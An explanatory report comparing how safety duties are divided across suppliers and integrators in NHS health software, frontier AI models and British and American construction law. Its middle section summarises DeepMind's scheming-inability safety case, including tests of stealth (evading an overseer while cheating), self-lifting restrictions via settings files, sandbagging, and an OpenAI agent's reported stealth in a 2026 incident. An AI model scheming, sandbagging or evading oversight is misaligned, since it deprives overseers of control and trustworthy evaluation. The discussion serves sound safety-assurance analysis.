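Health bodies still only have to "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, which date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Compliance is therefore not the legal requirement that Oskrochi and colleagues describe. Parliament has since provided a power to set standards that health bodies must comply with (in force since July 2025) and a power to extend that duty to IT suppliers (from February 2026). Future versions of the two standards will probably use both.

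No central body monitors compliance either. Crossrail, by contrast, needed the regulator's authorisation to open its railway, and it had a dedicated team to chase every open item. That probably explains part of the difference between the two records, but the comparison is rough because Crossrail was a single new project with a large budget, while a hospital may have hundreds of products, some of them older than the standards.

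NHS England is now reviewing both standards. In 2025 it held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers, who wanted to keep the requirements mandatory but said they did not adequately cover AI or complex interactions between systems. In a public consultation in 2026, NHS England asked whether its guidance should extend to AI, and whether the standards should cover integration with other companies' systems and organisations' accountability for risks that can pass between systems.

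### Bounded functions and frozen versions

All four arrangements work best for a component with a bounded function. An axle counter shows whether a track is clear or occupied, and an engineer can list the ways it might be wrong. A general-purpose language model accepts any text and can produce any text. A single listed failure, such as "the draft contains a dangerous error", includes a doubled dose, an omitted allergy and a wrongly reassuring answer about chest pain, each of which needs a different safeguard.

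A general-purpose component can be analysed if the application needs only a few predictable functions from it. Companies use databases for almost anything, but Ye and Kelly could analyse one because their application needed only five operations with predictable results. An integrator could narrow a language model in the same way, for example by letting it only choose among 40 replies that doctors have approved. The model could then fail only by giving the wrong reply, replying late or not replying. But the clinic mainly wanted the assistant to answer questions that nobody had foreseen, and it would lose most of that benefit.

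These components also have a frozen version. The failure rate in a safety manual applies only to the hardware and software versions the manual identifies, so a new version needs new evidence. A model provider may keep a dated version available for a while, which gives the integrator something stable to test. But the provider decides when to withdraw it, and the integrator then has to repeat its tests on the successor.

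Health software has partly moved from single, complete releases to continual small updates, and NHS England gives this shift as one reason for revising its standards. The manufacturer still usually knows what it has changed in an update and can look up which hazards the change affects. When a provider retrains a model, nobody can list all the changes and the hazards they affect, because the training may alter the model's answers on subjects the provider never meant to change.

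## Can a customer reuse a model developer's safety case?

Frontier developers do not yet offer component safety cases for their models. Barrett and colleagues therefore gave RobotCorp, the imaginary robotics company in their trial, the closest substitute they could find. This was a safety case that Google DeepMind had published about its own use of its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was almost useless to RobotCorp, and the reasons show what a customer would need from a model provider.

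### DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the case in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the top-level claim is that a given model in a given deployment could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, meaning it had such goals. Nobody knows how to prove that a model's goals are good, so the case instead tries to show that the model lacks the ability to do serious damage. Safety researchers call this an inability argument.

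Two abilities matter here. Stealth is the ability to get round basic oversight. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use the details of one's own deployment. The argument has two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
- The model lacks at least one of the two.

An analogy with employees partly supports the first branch. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company. If AI agents work under oversight at least as good, and resemble people in the ways that matter, an agent would need the same rare skill to sabotage the company.

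The second branch depends on five tests for stealth and 11 for situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model answers customer-support tickets and can resolve more of them by cheating, but it must avoid getting caught by an overseer. Most of the awareness tests check whether the model realises that it can lift a restriction on itself by changing a settings file.

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives the results for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had 50 attempts at each test. The model never succeeded on eight of the 11 awareness tests, and its best success rate on the others was 42 per cent. It rarely succeeded on three of the five stealth tests, but it succeeded about 44 and 35 per cent of the time on the other two, similar to human performance. The argument can still hold despite that result, because it requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities.

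Six months later, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) restated the argument for a newer model, which solved three of 11 awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. Both sets of results date from 2025, so a buyer can learn little from them about the models on sale now.

### What the external reviewers found

Six people carried out the external review, which appeared in April 2026. Each worked about one day a week for three months, so the whole review took roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise they relied on published documents. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and found its argument unusually explicit for a public justification for releasing a frontier model. They also found important gaps for anyone basing a deployment decision on it,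 and thought these gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

DeepMind's paper does not define "severe harm", which leaves a gap in the top-level claim. In a separate paper on safety, DeepMind describes severe harms as incidents large enough to significantly harm humanity, and leaves the exact threshold to society. The reviewers could not test the claim without a threshold, so they chose their own: a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They based it on a New York law about frontier AI and a British government scale for security risks. DeepMind has not endorsed the $1 billion figure.

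The reviewers also could not tell which system the claim was about. "The model" might mean the language model alone, or the language model with its memory, tools and surrounding software. "Internal deployment" might mean deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers drew up their own description of the system, with 11 components that range from the people who set tasks to the software that logs what the agent does. DeepMind mainly tested one of these components, the language model.

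The other components matter because they can supply an ability the language model lacks. A model may be bad at discovering its situation, but the prompt may describe it, and stored notes from earlier sessions can add more detail. The safety case then depends only on the claim about stealth. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as people on two of the five stealth tests, although the reviewers consider those two tests poor measures of stealth because persuasiveness or a hurried overseer could also explain the scores.

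The reviewers' most damaging finding concerns the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph with an intuitive analogy. They offer two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

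Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike counts as severe by their definition. Both incidents were accidents, and someone who intends harm has more to hide. But an agent would not need exceptional stealth to make a harmful change look like the kind of mistake that overseers already miss. One clear counterexample refutes a claim that such harm cannot happen, though it does not show how likely the harm is.

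Nine of the 11 awareness tests are variations on the settings-file problem, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. DeepMind also took no measures against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The reviewers concluded that the results are moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was bad at these particular tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use.

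The case also applies only briefly, since DeepMind meant it to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. During that time, the model's developers would be trying to improve planning and awareness of context, because these make a product more useful. Progress on either could invalidate the case.

### RobotCorp tries to use it

Stephen Barrett led both the review and the RobotCorp trial, which he and his colleagues published in August 2026. Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy spent 12 weeks on the trial, supported by Barrett and the safety-case specialist Robin Bloomfield. Some played the experts who write a safety case, and others played the managers who use it to make decisions. The trial's main purpose was to test a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a safety case.

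RobotCorp's robots work beside people in places such as car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to make software development faster and cheaper. The company already has an adequate safety case for code that people write, so the team considered only the new dangers of scheming and mistakes by the agent. RobotCorp requires a very low risk of injury, and losses from faulty code must stay below $10 million.

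The team ran into three obstacles. The most obvious was that DeepMind's safety case covered only use inside Google, where DeepMind could make assumptions about the quality of oversight.

The harm threshold was also far too high for RobotCorp. The reviewers assumed that the DeepMind case rules out only losses above $1 billion, and RobotCorp's limit is 100 times lower. A case with that threshold would not rule out a robot killing a worker or a $200 million product recall, either of which would be unacceptable to RobotCorp. RobotCorp can't simply put its own figure into the argument, because smaller harms are usually easier to cause and to hide, so a model might cause them with much less stealth than the argument assumes.

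The remaining obstacle was the number of unresolved defeaters. DeepMind had listed several, for example that an AI may act faster than its overseers can respond, and that companies have economic reasons to oversee AI less closely than they oversee staff. The reviewers had added others. A customer that borrows the claim takes on all these doubts and usually has less information for resolving them.

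Barrett and colleagues argue that the main problem is that DeepMind presented an inability case when it was in fact a control case, in which safety depends on the measures around the model. A misaligned model needs exceptional stealth only if the oversight would catch a less stealthy one, so under weaker oversight a less stealthy model could do the same damage. A customer that buys access to Gemini does not get Google's oversight with it.

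In safety-contract terms, Google's internal oversight is the assumption, and it does not hold at RobotCorp. RobotCorp could not have reproduced that oversight, because DeepMind described it only in general terms. The reviewers found no account of who reviews the agent's work, how quickly they can step in or who can shut the agent down.

### What RobotCorp did instead

The team gave up on general use across the company and limited the agent to product development. It also redrew the boundary of the system, which now consists of the agent as RobotCorp has configured it, the checks on its code, and physical safeguards that should prevent injury even if harmful code reaches a robot. Gemini 2.5 as Google supplies it is outside the boundary. RobotCorp relies on its own controls and does not claim that the model's goals are good.

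The new top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty, at any time in the life of the products. The team divided this allowance by cause:

| Cause of harm | Maximum probability | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious people | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
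| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Partly developed |

These figures add up to 1 in 10,000, but that total has no derivation, and the team records this as an open defeater. The draft also contains an error one level down. Scheming could do harm through the robots' code or through the agent's actions on the company's own systems, but the draft allows 1 in 40,000 for the robots' code alone, which leaves nothing for the other route.

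The team withdrew DeepMind's premise that oversight works as well on AI as on people, because the premise included no quantity and so no measurement could count against it. RobotCorp would instead plant harmful changes and measure what share its checks stop. The team has not yet set the share that the checks must stop. The checks have to work against an imagined adversary that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer. This removed four of the ten defeaters about oversight, because all four attacked the idea that a human reviewer can outwit the agent.

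The team kept the inability argument in the draft as extra support, although they considered it flawed and planned to remove it. Once they removed it, RobotCorp's argument would contain nothing from DeepMind's.

The three-month claim applies to a stated configuration of the model version, the software around it and the agent's permissions. If any of these changes, for example if a Gemini 2.6 replaces Gemini 2.5, the agent may still propose code but may not add it to the product until the new configuration has passed the tests. This rule works only if RobotCorp learns of every change, including Google's.

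The team acknowledges that revalidation also has limits. An agent may become more capable as it gathers context and gets to know the code and its reviewers, without any change that would trigger a new test. Suspending the agent would not affect code already in customers' robots, so for those RobotCorp would rely on the physical safeguards, audits and, if necessary, a recall.

Even this redesigned argument could not justify deployment, because the evidence for the new controls did not exist yet. The team therefore changed the decision. At a gate review, a checkpoint in the project, the head of product development would decide whether to pay for further work on the controls and the evidence, rather than whether to deploy the agent. A mistake here would cost money but would not put anybody next to an unsafe robot. Barrett and colleagues think that real companies often reframe decisions in this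 way. But a customer wants a safety case to decide whether to deploy, and the trial did not reach that decision. The team also did not estimate whether the agent would save more than its controls cost.

### What providers could supply

The component safety case that Barrett and colleagues recommend for frontier models would have three elements.

The provider would list the conditions under which its claims hold and the integrator's resulting obligations. DeepMind's list would have had to describe the internal oversight in enough detail for RobotCorp to copy it or recognize that it could not.

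The provider would also describe how the model can fail or be attacked, how it might scheme, and how reliable it is. Without this, each integrator has to work out the hazards from scratch and may miss some. When RobotCorp's team compared its draft with British government guidance on human insiders, it found risks it had missed, such as an AI having a bad influence on employees. A provider that has seen its model used in many settings could probably offer a better starting list of hazards.

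Finally, the provider would publish its capability tests in a form that helps integrators decide how strong an adversary their controls must withstand. It would identify the configuration it tested, so that integrators would know when the results no longer applied. RobotCorp had to assume an adversary as good as its best reviewer. Test results might show that this assumption was too weak, or that it was stricter than necessary and made the controls too expensive.

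None of this is a claim that the model is safe. Two other kinds of component case would give a customer more. An inability case that made no assumptions about oversight would hold for any customer. Barrett and colleagues expect that such arguments will no longer work for the most capable models, citing the stealth and awareness that an OpenAI agent showed in a 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. An alignment case would argue that the model's goals are safe in every setting, but Barrett and colleagues know of no such case.

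Lee and colleagues stress that a model's safety depends on the prompts, tools and documents around it, which is a problem even for the modest version. For example, Google's tests of a bare model might badly underestimate RobotCorp's agent, which has tools and a memory. A provider could partly solve this by testing a few common configurations and publishing the results for each, but a customer with an unusual setup would still have to do most of the testing itself.

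### Limits of the trial, and what a provider could reply

The trial's evidence against reusing DeepMind's argument is much stronger than its evidence that RobotCorp's alternative would work. Any reader can check, without a real robotics company, that DeepMind's argument covers only internal use and leaves severe harm undefined. But RobotCorp is fictional, its controls exist only on paper, and the team developed its alternative argument for only one risk. Barrett and colleagues also had no component safety case for an AI model to try, so they infer the benefits of such cases from other industries.

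The review and the trial are not independent either. Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both, and both use Assurance 2.0, a strict method Bloomfield helped develop for building and checking safety cases. To finish a case under this method, its writers must answer every defeater or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. Reviewers with a looser standard might have found more to reuse.

Google could reply that it never offered the case to customers. In its September 2025 framework, Google called its capability levels for misalignment exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and did not tie them to any criteria for accepting risk. It repeated this position in the Gemini 3 Pro report two months later. On this view, the RobotCorp team criticised research for not doing the job of product documentation. That is a fair defence of DeepMind, but the customer still lacks documentation written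 for its use.

Google's newer rules do not require a safety case for every significant risk. In April 2026, Google introduced "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but may arise below its critical levels, and put stealth and situational awareness in this category. A model that reaches a tracked level gets an assessment of the remaining risk, but Google requires a supplemental safety case only at the critical levels.

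Google and the customer also need to answer different questions. When Google assesses misuse, for example, it may consider that rival models are just as capable and have fewer safeguards, so releasing its own adds little risk. This makes sense for a developer deciding whether to release a model, but it would not help RobotCorp, because its robots are no safer when a competitor's model is equally dangerous.

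A provider with millions of customers cannot examine all their workplaces, but it could state assumptions of use, as makers of chips and sensors do for the same reason. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because a detailed account of how a model fails could help attackers and competitors. The external reviewers accept that developers may have to withhold some evidence. They suggest that a developer disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted outside reviewers. RobotCorp would probably not be one of those reviewers, so it would have to rely on their judgement.

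## How does construction law divide safety duties?

RobotCorp could not use DeepMind's safety case, partly because DeepMind had written it for its own purposes. In British construction, by contrast, the *Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015* require those who commission, design or build a structure to give one another the safety information they need. A project with more than one contractor must also have two coordinators, one for the design and one for the building work. Breaking these rules is a criminal offence.

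The two coordinator roles come from a 1992 European directive (92/57/EEC). According to *Performance Barriers for Coordination of Health and Safety during the Preconstruction Phase*, the directive was a response to evidence that many site accidents start with decisions made before work begins. The directive did not specify who should fill the two roles, and Britain has since redesigned the first one twice.

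### Five duty holders

The regulations assign roles by what people do, whatever their contracts call them. A designer, for instance, is anyone who prepares or changes a design in the course of business, and a design includes a specification of materials. A client that insists on a particular roof panel can therefore become a designer too. Many of the duties apply "so far as is reasonably practicable", which in British law means a company may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

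The **client** is the person or organisation the project is for. Under regulation 4, it must make suitable arrangements for managing the project, allow enough time and resources, and keep the arrangements under review. It must also give relevant information to every designer and contractor, including those still bidding. If more than one contractor is likely to work on the project, the client must appoint the two coordinators in writing (regulation 5) and take reasonable steps to see that they do their jobs (regulation 4). Under regulation 6, it must notify the authorities of any project that will take more than 500 person-days, or more than 30 working days with over 20 people on site at once.

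**Designer.** Regulation 9 requires designers to eliminate foreseeable risks to people who will build, maintain, clean or work in the structure. If they cannot eliminate a risk, they must reduce or control it and tell the principal designer about it. They must also supply enough information with the design for everyone else to meet their duties. Under regulation 10, whoever commissions a design from abroad must ensure that it meets regulation 9. If that person is also based outside Britain, the client must ensure this.

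The **principal designer** coordinates the design phase. Regulation 11 requires it to plan, manage and monitor that phase, to identify and control foreseeable risks, and to ensure that all designers cooperate and comply with regulation 9. In safety-case terms, it is responsible for interface claims about how the designers' work fits together.

Regulation 13 gives the **principal contractor** a similar coordinating job for the building phase. It organises cooperation between contractors, including those who follow one another on the site, and ensures that they keep to a common plan. Regulation 14 requires it to consult the workers and let them see safety information. It may withhold information from them if disclosure would seriously damage a company's business, but the duties to pass information between companies contain no such exception.

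Under regulation 15, each contractor must plan, manage and monitor its own work, supervise its own people, and obey directions from either coordinator.

Regulation 8 adds general duties. Designers and contractors must not accept work for which they lack the skills, and whoever appoints them must take reasonable steps to check that they have them. All duty holders must cooperate with anyone else working on the project or an adjoining site, as far as that person needs it to fulfil their own duties.

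These duties overlap a good deal. If an architect designs a roof that nobody can repair safely, the architect may have breached regulation 9, the principal designer regulation 11, and the client regulation 4 if it allowed too little time for the design. None of them can avoid responsibility by showing that someone else was also responsible for the roof.

### Three documents

Duty holders pass the information along in three documents. Suppose a clinic is extending its building, and an old survey shows that some of the existing roof panels will break if anyone steps on them.

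1. The survey is part of the **pre-construction information**, which covers everything relevant that the client has or can reasonably obtain. The clinic must give it to the designers and contractors, with help from the principal designer. On reading it, the architect moves the new air-conditioning units from the roof to the ground, so that nobody will have to cross the panels to service them.
2. The builders still have to work beside the panels to attach the extension. The architect reports this remaining risk to the principal designer, who must pass it on to the principal contractor. Before the site opens, the principal contractor writes the **construction phase plan**, which sets out the site rules and the safety arrangements. Here it requires barriers around the panels. The principal contractor has to keep the plan up to date as the work proceeds.
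3. The principal designer prepares the **health and safety file**, which contains what people will need to know for later projects, such as the position of the panels. If the principal designer leaves early, the principal contractor takes over the file. At the end it goes to the clinic, which must keep it available and pass it on to any buyer. A roofer may need it 20 years later.

Regulation 12 governs the plan and the file. *Managing health and safety in construction* (2015), official guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains that every project needs a plan, but only projects with more than one contractor need a file.

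These documents list hazards and precautions, much as a railway supplier lists its application conditions, but they are not safety cases, because nobody has to state a top-level claim and argue for it. No regulator approves the plan before work starts. The client has to make sure the plan exists, and HSE receives a notice of the larger projects with names, dates and numbers of workers.

### Who is responsible by default

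A client cannot get rid of its duties by contract. Under the 1994 regulations it could, by appointing an agent who then declared to HSE that it was the only client in law. The law firm Willans explains in *Managing health and safety in construction* that this arrangement was abolished in 2007 mainly to stop clients from transferring their criminal liability. A client may pay others to help, but it remains liable. If a project has several clients, they may agree in writing to treat one of them as the client, but the rest must still cooperate and hand over relevant information.

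HSE accepts that many clients know little about building, and does not expect them to take an active part in managing the work. It still holds them accountable because they choose the designers and contractors and decide how much money and time the project gets. A clinic may not know how to work safely beside a fragile roof, for example, but only the clinic can give the principal contractor another two weeks to do so.

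Under regulation 5 of CDM 2015, a client that does not appoint a principal designer or principal contractor must do that job itself. The previous regulations already had such a rule for larger projects, according to *CDM 2007 v CDM 2015*, a comparison by the law firm CMS. A client therefore cannot avoid the duties by saving the fee. The rule makes somebody liable, but it does not ensure that they are competent to do the work. For example, a clinic that does not appoint a principal designer is unlikely to be good at checking an architect's drawings.

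When people have work done on their own homes, regulation 7 passes most of the client's duties to the contractor, or to the principal contractor if there are several contractors. The householder can instead agree in writing that the principal designer will take them on. If the householder appoints no coordinators, the designer in control of the design phase and the contractor in control of the building phase get the roles automatically, whereas a business that appoints none takes on the coordinators' duties itself.

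Before 2015, householders had no client duties. The directive did not allow that exemption, and by then two-thirds or more of construction deaths occurred on sites with fewer than 15 workers. HSE's *Consultation on replacement of the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007* (2014) estimated that the new rules would require coordinators on almost a million more small household and business projects a year. HSE expected the coordinators on most of these projects to do little beyond what a responsible designer or builder already did.

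### Why the design coordinator changed twice

The principal contractor has kept its name and much the same core duties since 1994, but the design coordinator has had three names. The first was the planning supervisor, a role British lawmakers invented to satisfy the directive, as Griffiths explains in *Planning supervisor*. The planning supervisor had to ensure that designs took adequate account of safety, take reasonable steps to make the designers cooperate, and advise the client and contractors. It also had to ensure that somebody prepared a health and safety plan before building began.

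Anyone competent could be the planning supervisor, including the client. The Institution of Structural Engineers warned in *Who can be a planning supervisor?* that a project without an independent one risked losing some objectivity. But an independent supervisor had to influence designs that other people controlled.

In 2000/01, 105 construction workers died in accidents, the most for over a decade, and the government summoned the industry to explain its record. The review that followed raised concerns about complicated rules, too much paperwork, too little attention to clients and, in HSE's words, "the failure of the planning supervisor role".

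The 2007 regulations replaced the planning supervisor with the CDM co-ordinator, who advised the client and had "enhanced duties" to assist the client and coordinate safety measures, according to the regulations' *Explanatory Note*. The principal contractor, who would have to carry out the plan, became responsible for preparing it. Clients also had to get information to the designers and contractors, when before they had only had to supply it to the planning supervisor, according to Fenwick Elliott's *The new CDM Regulations*. These changes were meant to engage the client and strengthen coordination through a better adviser.

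An evaluation published in 2012 found that the industry preferred the 2007 regulations to the old ones, but that coordination before building started was often poorly established. HSE concluded that clients often appointed the CDM co-ordinator too late and gave it too few resources, and that it was often not properly part of the project team. A co-ordinator appointed after the main design decisions was too late to advise on them. The role frequently added paperwork and cost but little value.

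The principal designer role, introduced in 2015, was meant to fix this by giving coordination to someone with control. Regulation 5 requires the client to appoint "a designer with control over the pre-construction phase", so the coordinator should be somebody who can change the design. HSE wanted coordination to be part of design work rather than added on by an outside firm, and predicted savings of £30 million a year. HSE also required a principal designer on every project with more than one contractor, whereas the earlier role of CDM co-ordinator had been compulsory only on projects of more than 30 days or 500 person-days.

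A principal designer gains control but loses independence, because it may have to judge its own firm's drawings. The law firm Nabarro reported in *The end of an independent CDM coordinator* that only 52 per cent of those who answered the consultation supported the proposal, and that some doubted designers would want the role.

Ndekugri, Ankrah and Adaku (2021), in *The design coordination role at the pre-construction stage of construction projects*, held 14 discussion groups with 89 people from the industry. Participants most often mentioned the principal contractor serving as principal designer, with support from safety advisers and designers (14 times). They mentioned clients in the role 11 times, lead designers with support from advisers eight times, and lead designers alone four times. These numbers count remarks, not projects, but they suggest that projects often still used the outside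 adviser whom HSE had hoped to make unnecessary.

It is hard to tell whether any version of the role saved lives. Deaths among construction workers fell to an average of 53 a year between 2007/08 and 2011/12, about half the number in 2000/01. But the role in those years was the CDM co-ordinator, which HSE judged often ineffective, and construction also declined after the 2008 financial crisis. The current role has lasted longer than its predecessor. HSE's *Principal designers*, updated in January 2026, still describes a designer who takes control of the design phase.

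### Occupied high-rise buildings

The 2015 regulations mainly protect the people who build, maintain and clean a structure or work in it. After the Grenfell Tower fire, Parliament passed the Building Safety Act 2022, which among other things protects the people who live in tall buildings. Its rules for occupied buildings apply in England to buildings that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high and contain at least two homes.

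The Act divides responsibility by ownership. An accountable person is a person or organisation that owns the common parts of the building, such as the stairs and corridors, or has a legal duty to repair them. A building may have several accountable persons, and the one responsible for the structure and exterior is the principal accountable person.

Each accountable person must assess the risks of fire spread and structural failure in its own part of the building and take all reasonable steps to control them. The principal accountable person then prepares a safety case report for the whole building. The report contains all the accountable persons' assessments and briefly describes the steps they have taken.

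Suppose an investment company owns a tower and is responsible for its outer walls and main staircase, while a housing association leases the lowest five floors and has to maintain their corridors. The association assesses its corridors and fire doors, and the company assesses the rest. If the association's doors do not close properly, smoke from a fire on the third floor can fill the staircase that everybody above depends on. The company's assessment of the staircase therefore relies on the association's doors. Two separate assessments could easily miss this connection, which is the kind of reason the Act requires accountable persons to cooperate.

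Of the legal arrangements for buildings, this one is closest to a divided safety case. It also has an outside check that the construction phase plan lacks. The principal accountable person must apply for a building assessment certificate when the Building Safety Regulator directs them to, and the regulator examines the report before deciding whether to issue it. But a building is easier to divide than an AI product, because the accountable persons can walk through it together.

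The reforms after Grenfell also changed the rules for new buildings. Since October 2023, England's building regulations have included a part on "dutyholders and competence" (copy published by Ribble Valley Borough Council). It requires clients to make suitable arrangements for complying with building standards and creates a second set of principal designers and principal contractors for that purpose. The same company can hold the same role in both sets.

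### The American policy on shared sites

The United States has no equivalent of the principal designer in its federal safety law. Its Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) starts from a hazard and asks how each employer on the site relates to it. A directive from 1999 sets out four categories. Suppose that a crane crew knocks a guard rail off a high platform where painters are working:

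| Category | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Creating employer | Caused the hazard | The crane company |
| Exposing employer | Has workers in danger from it | The painting company |
| Correcting employer | Has the job of putting such hazards right | The scaffolding company that maintains the rails |
| Controlling employer | Has general authority over the site and can require others to fix hazards | The general contractor |

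OSHA can penalise all four for the same missing rail, but it requires different things of each. If the painting company has no authority to replace the rail, it must ask the crane company or the general contractor to replace it, warn its painters and protect them in some other way. If the danger is extreme, it must take them off the job. The general contractor must take reasonable care to prevent and find hazards, but it doesn't have to inspect as often as the painting company or know as much about painting. Its authority may come from its contract or from how it runs the site in practice.

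This policy deals well with existing hazards because it gives a role to everyone who could address them. It does much less to prevent hazards at the design stage. An architect who never takes charge of the site usually has no duty under it, and neither does a client that leaves everything to a general contractor. The policy also doesn't require anyone to write a plan or keep a file for the next owner.

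Contractors have also disputed whether an employer can be liable for danger to another company's workers. In 2015 OSHA cited Hensel Phelps, the general contractor for a new public library in Austin, Texas, because a subcontractor's employees were working beside an unsupported wall of earth. No Hensel Phelps employees were exposed to the danger. A judge accepted that the company controlled the site but dismissed the citation because a 1981 appeal ruling had held that OSHA's rules protected only an employer's own staff.

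In November 2018 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi reversed that decision. It found the statute unclear and deferred to the government's reading, under which a controlling employer can be liable for danger to any employer's workers. Several other appeals courts had already accepted the policy. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended this kind of deference to agencies, but added that this alone was no reason to overturn earlier rulings. The Hensel Phelps decision therefore stands, but a contractor in a part of the country without such a ruling now has a better chance of successfully challenging the policy.

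## Who gets prosecuted under construction safety law?

Clients, designers and builders all have duties under the 2015 regulations, but nearly all the convictions are for builders' duties. HASpod (2019), a firm that sells help with complying, compiles a list from HSE's public register. After an update in November 2023 the list contained 191 convictions, the latest from July of that year. Sorting them by duty gives this result:

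| Duty | Convictions | Total fines |
|---|---|---|
| Principal contractor's duties | 73 | £7.6 million |
| Site rules, such as keeping structures stable | 54 | £3.4 million |
| Contractor's general duties | 48 | £4.1 million |
| Client's duties | 14 | £0.9 million |
| General duties that apply to several parties | 1 | £0.3 million |
| Principal designer's duties | 1 | £10,000 |
| Designer's duties | 0 | £0 |

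Regulation 13, the principal contractor's main duty, accounts for 72 of the 73 convictions in the top row. The site rules also apply mainly to contractors, so about 92 per cent of the convictions are for builders' duties.

Most projects have more contractors than clients or designers, which explains part of the imbalance, but not the gap between the two coordinators. Projects that need a principal designer also need a principal contractor, so there should be about as many of each, but there are 73 convictions of principal contractors for every conviction of a principal designer.

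Each breach counts separately, so even the figure for clients overstates how many of them were taken to court. The 14 convictions share only eight case numbers, and one case produced £562,000 of the £888,300 in fines. In another, a client was fined £170,000 for failing to ensure that suitable contractors removed asbestos that a survey had found on a demolition site, according to the British Safety Council's *CDM prosecutions*.

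Peter Gotch, a safety practitioner, reported a similar split in an earlier count, posted in a forum thread started by steven1980 (2021). Of the 120 charges he counted up to December 2019, 11 concerned clients' duties, one the principal designer's and 108 the builders'. HASpod's list for the same period has four fewer charges against builders but is otherwise the same.

Gotch also analysed about 300 convictions under the 2007 regulations. Clients, designers and design coordinators made up 18.7 per cent of those, compared with 10 per cent in Gotch's count for the 2015 regulations and 8 per cent in HASpod's longer list. Their share fell even though the 2015 reform was supposed to strengthen safety work at the design stage. This is partly because six of the 14 earlier convictions of designers and coordinators were for failing to notify HSE of a project, which is now the client's job.

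The total has since passed 200, according to Wustemann's *CDM 2015* (2026), which still uses HASpod's 2023 percentages for the breakdown. Principal contractors have continued to receive large fines, including one of £640,000 reported in HSE's *Construction company and roofing contractor fined thousands after worker sustained life-changing injuries*.

### What the list leaves out

The most important omission from HASpod's list is charges under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The Act requires every employer to protect its own workers (section 2) and other people affected by its work (section 3), and HSE can charge a company under it instead of the construction regulations. The largest fine in the list is £900,000, for a principal contractor on a site where a worker's excavator struck a live underground cable. The list leaves out a subcontractor in the same case because it had to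 pay £180,000 under the 1974 Act.

This gap affects clients and designers as well as builders, and it is hard to fill. Gotch points out that the register usually doesn't explain why HSE brought a case, so it is hard to tell from a search for convictions under the 1974 Act whether a defendant was a client or a contractor, or whether the case involved a building site or a factory.

The duty breached also doesn't reliably show what kind of company was convicted. A client that appoints no principal contractor must carry out the principal contractor's duties itself, so some of the 73 convictions in the top row may be of clients. HSE's *Cheshire-based property developer fined £45,000 for multiple construction site failures* describes a developer that had repeatedly failed in those duties. A list of convictions also excludes acquittals and the notices inspectors use to stop dangerous work or order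 improvements.

### A care home and a hotel

The one firm convicted of breaching a principal designer's duties is almost certainly Paul Humphries Architects, of Exmouth, Devon. On 1 March 2016, HSE inspectors visited an Exmouth care home where builders were putting up a large timber-framed extension. The failures they found put the lives of 80 residents at risk, according to Cedrec's *Principal contractor and principal designer fined for care home failures* (2018).

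The architecture firm designed the extension without considering that a fire in the new timber frame could spread into the occupied home, according to DAC Beachcroft's *HSE Shine The Spotlight On Principal Designers* (2019). Nobody was hurt. The architect pleaded guilty to two breaches of regulation 11 and was fined £20,000. The court convicted the builder, Coast & Country Construction, in its absence and fined it £150,000, according to Construction UK's *Two Companies Prosecuted For Serious Health And Safety Failures* (2018).

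Anyone relying on HASpod's list alone would conclude that only the designer had done wrong in this case. Its single entry for regulation 11 is a £10,000 fine from the same week, which is probably half of the architect's penalty. The builder's much larger fine is missing because HSE had charged the builder under the 1974 Act.

The other case concerns Moonfleet Manor, a Dorset hotel that stayed open while builders replaced its roof. On 13 June 2019 a three-year-old girl was leaving after a swimming lesson when a slate fell about five metres and fractured her skull. Surgeons removed fragments of slate from her head, and the court heard that a neurologist was hopeful she would recover fully.

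HSE found failures by all three of the main duty holders:

- Rocare, the principal contractor, had stacked new slates around the roof above scaffolding that lacked proper protection against falling objects. Brick guards around the edge, which are cheap and easy to buy, would have been the minimum.
- Quadra, the principal designer, had not properly assessed the risk of objects falling on people when the work was still at the planning stage.
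- The hotel had ignored requests to deal with the danger, although guests were using a busy route to the pool beside the work. The judge found that it cared more about guests' convenience and about not looking like a building site.

Earlier warnings included a fallen scaffold clip and an occasion when staff had to redirect guests immediately because of a crane, according to Solicitors Journal's *Hotel fined for safety failings after child's injury*.

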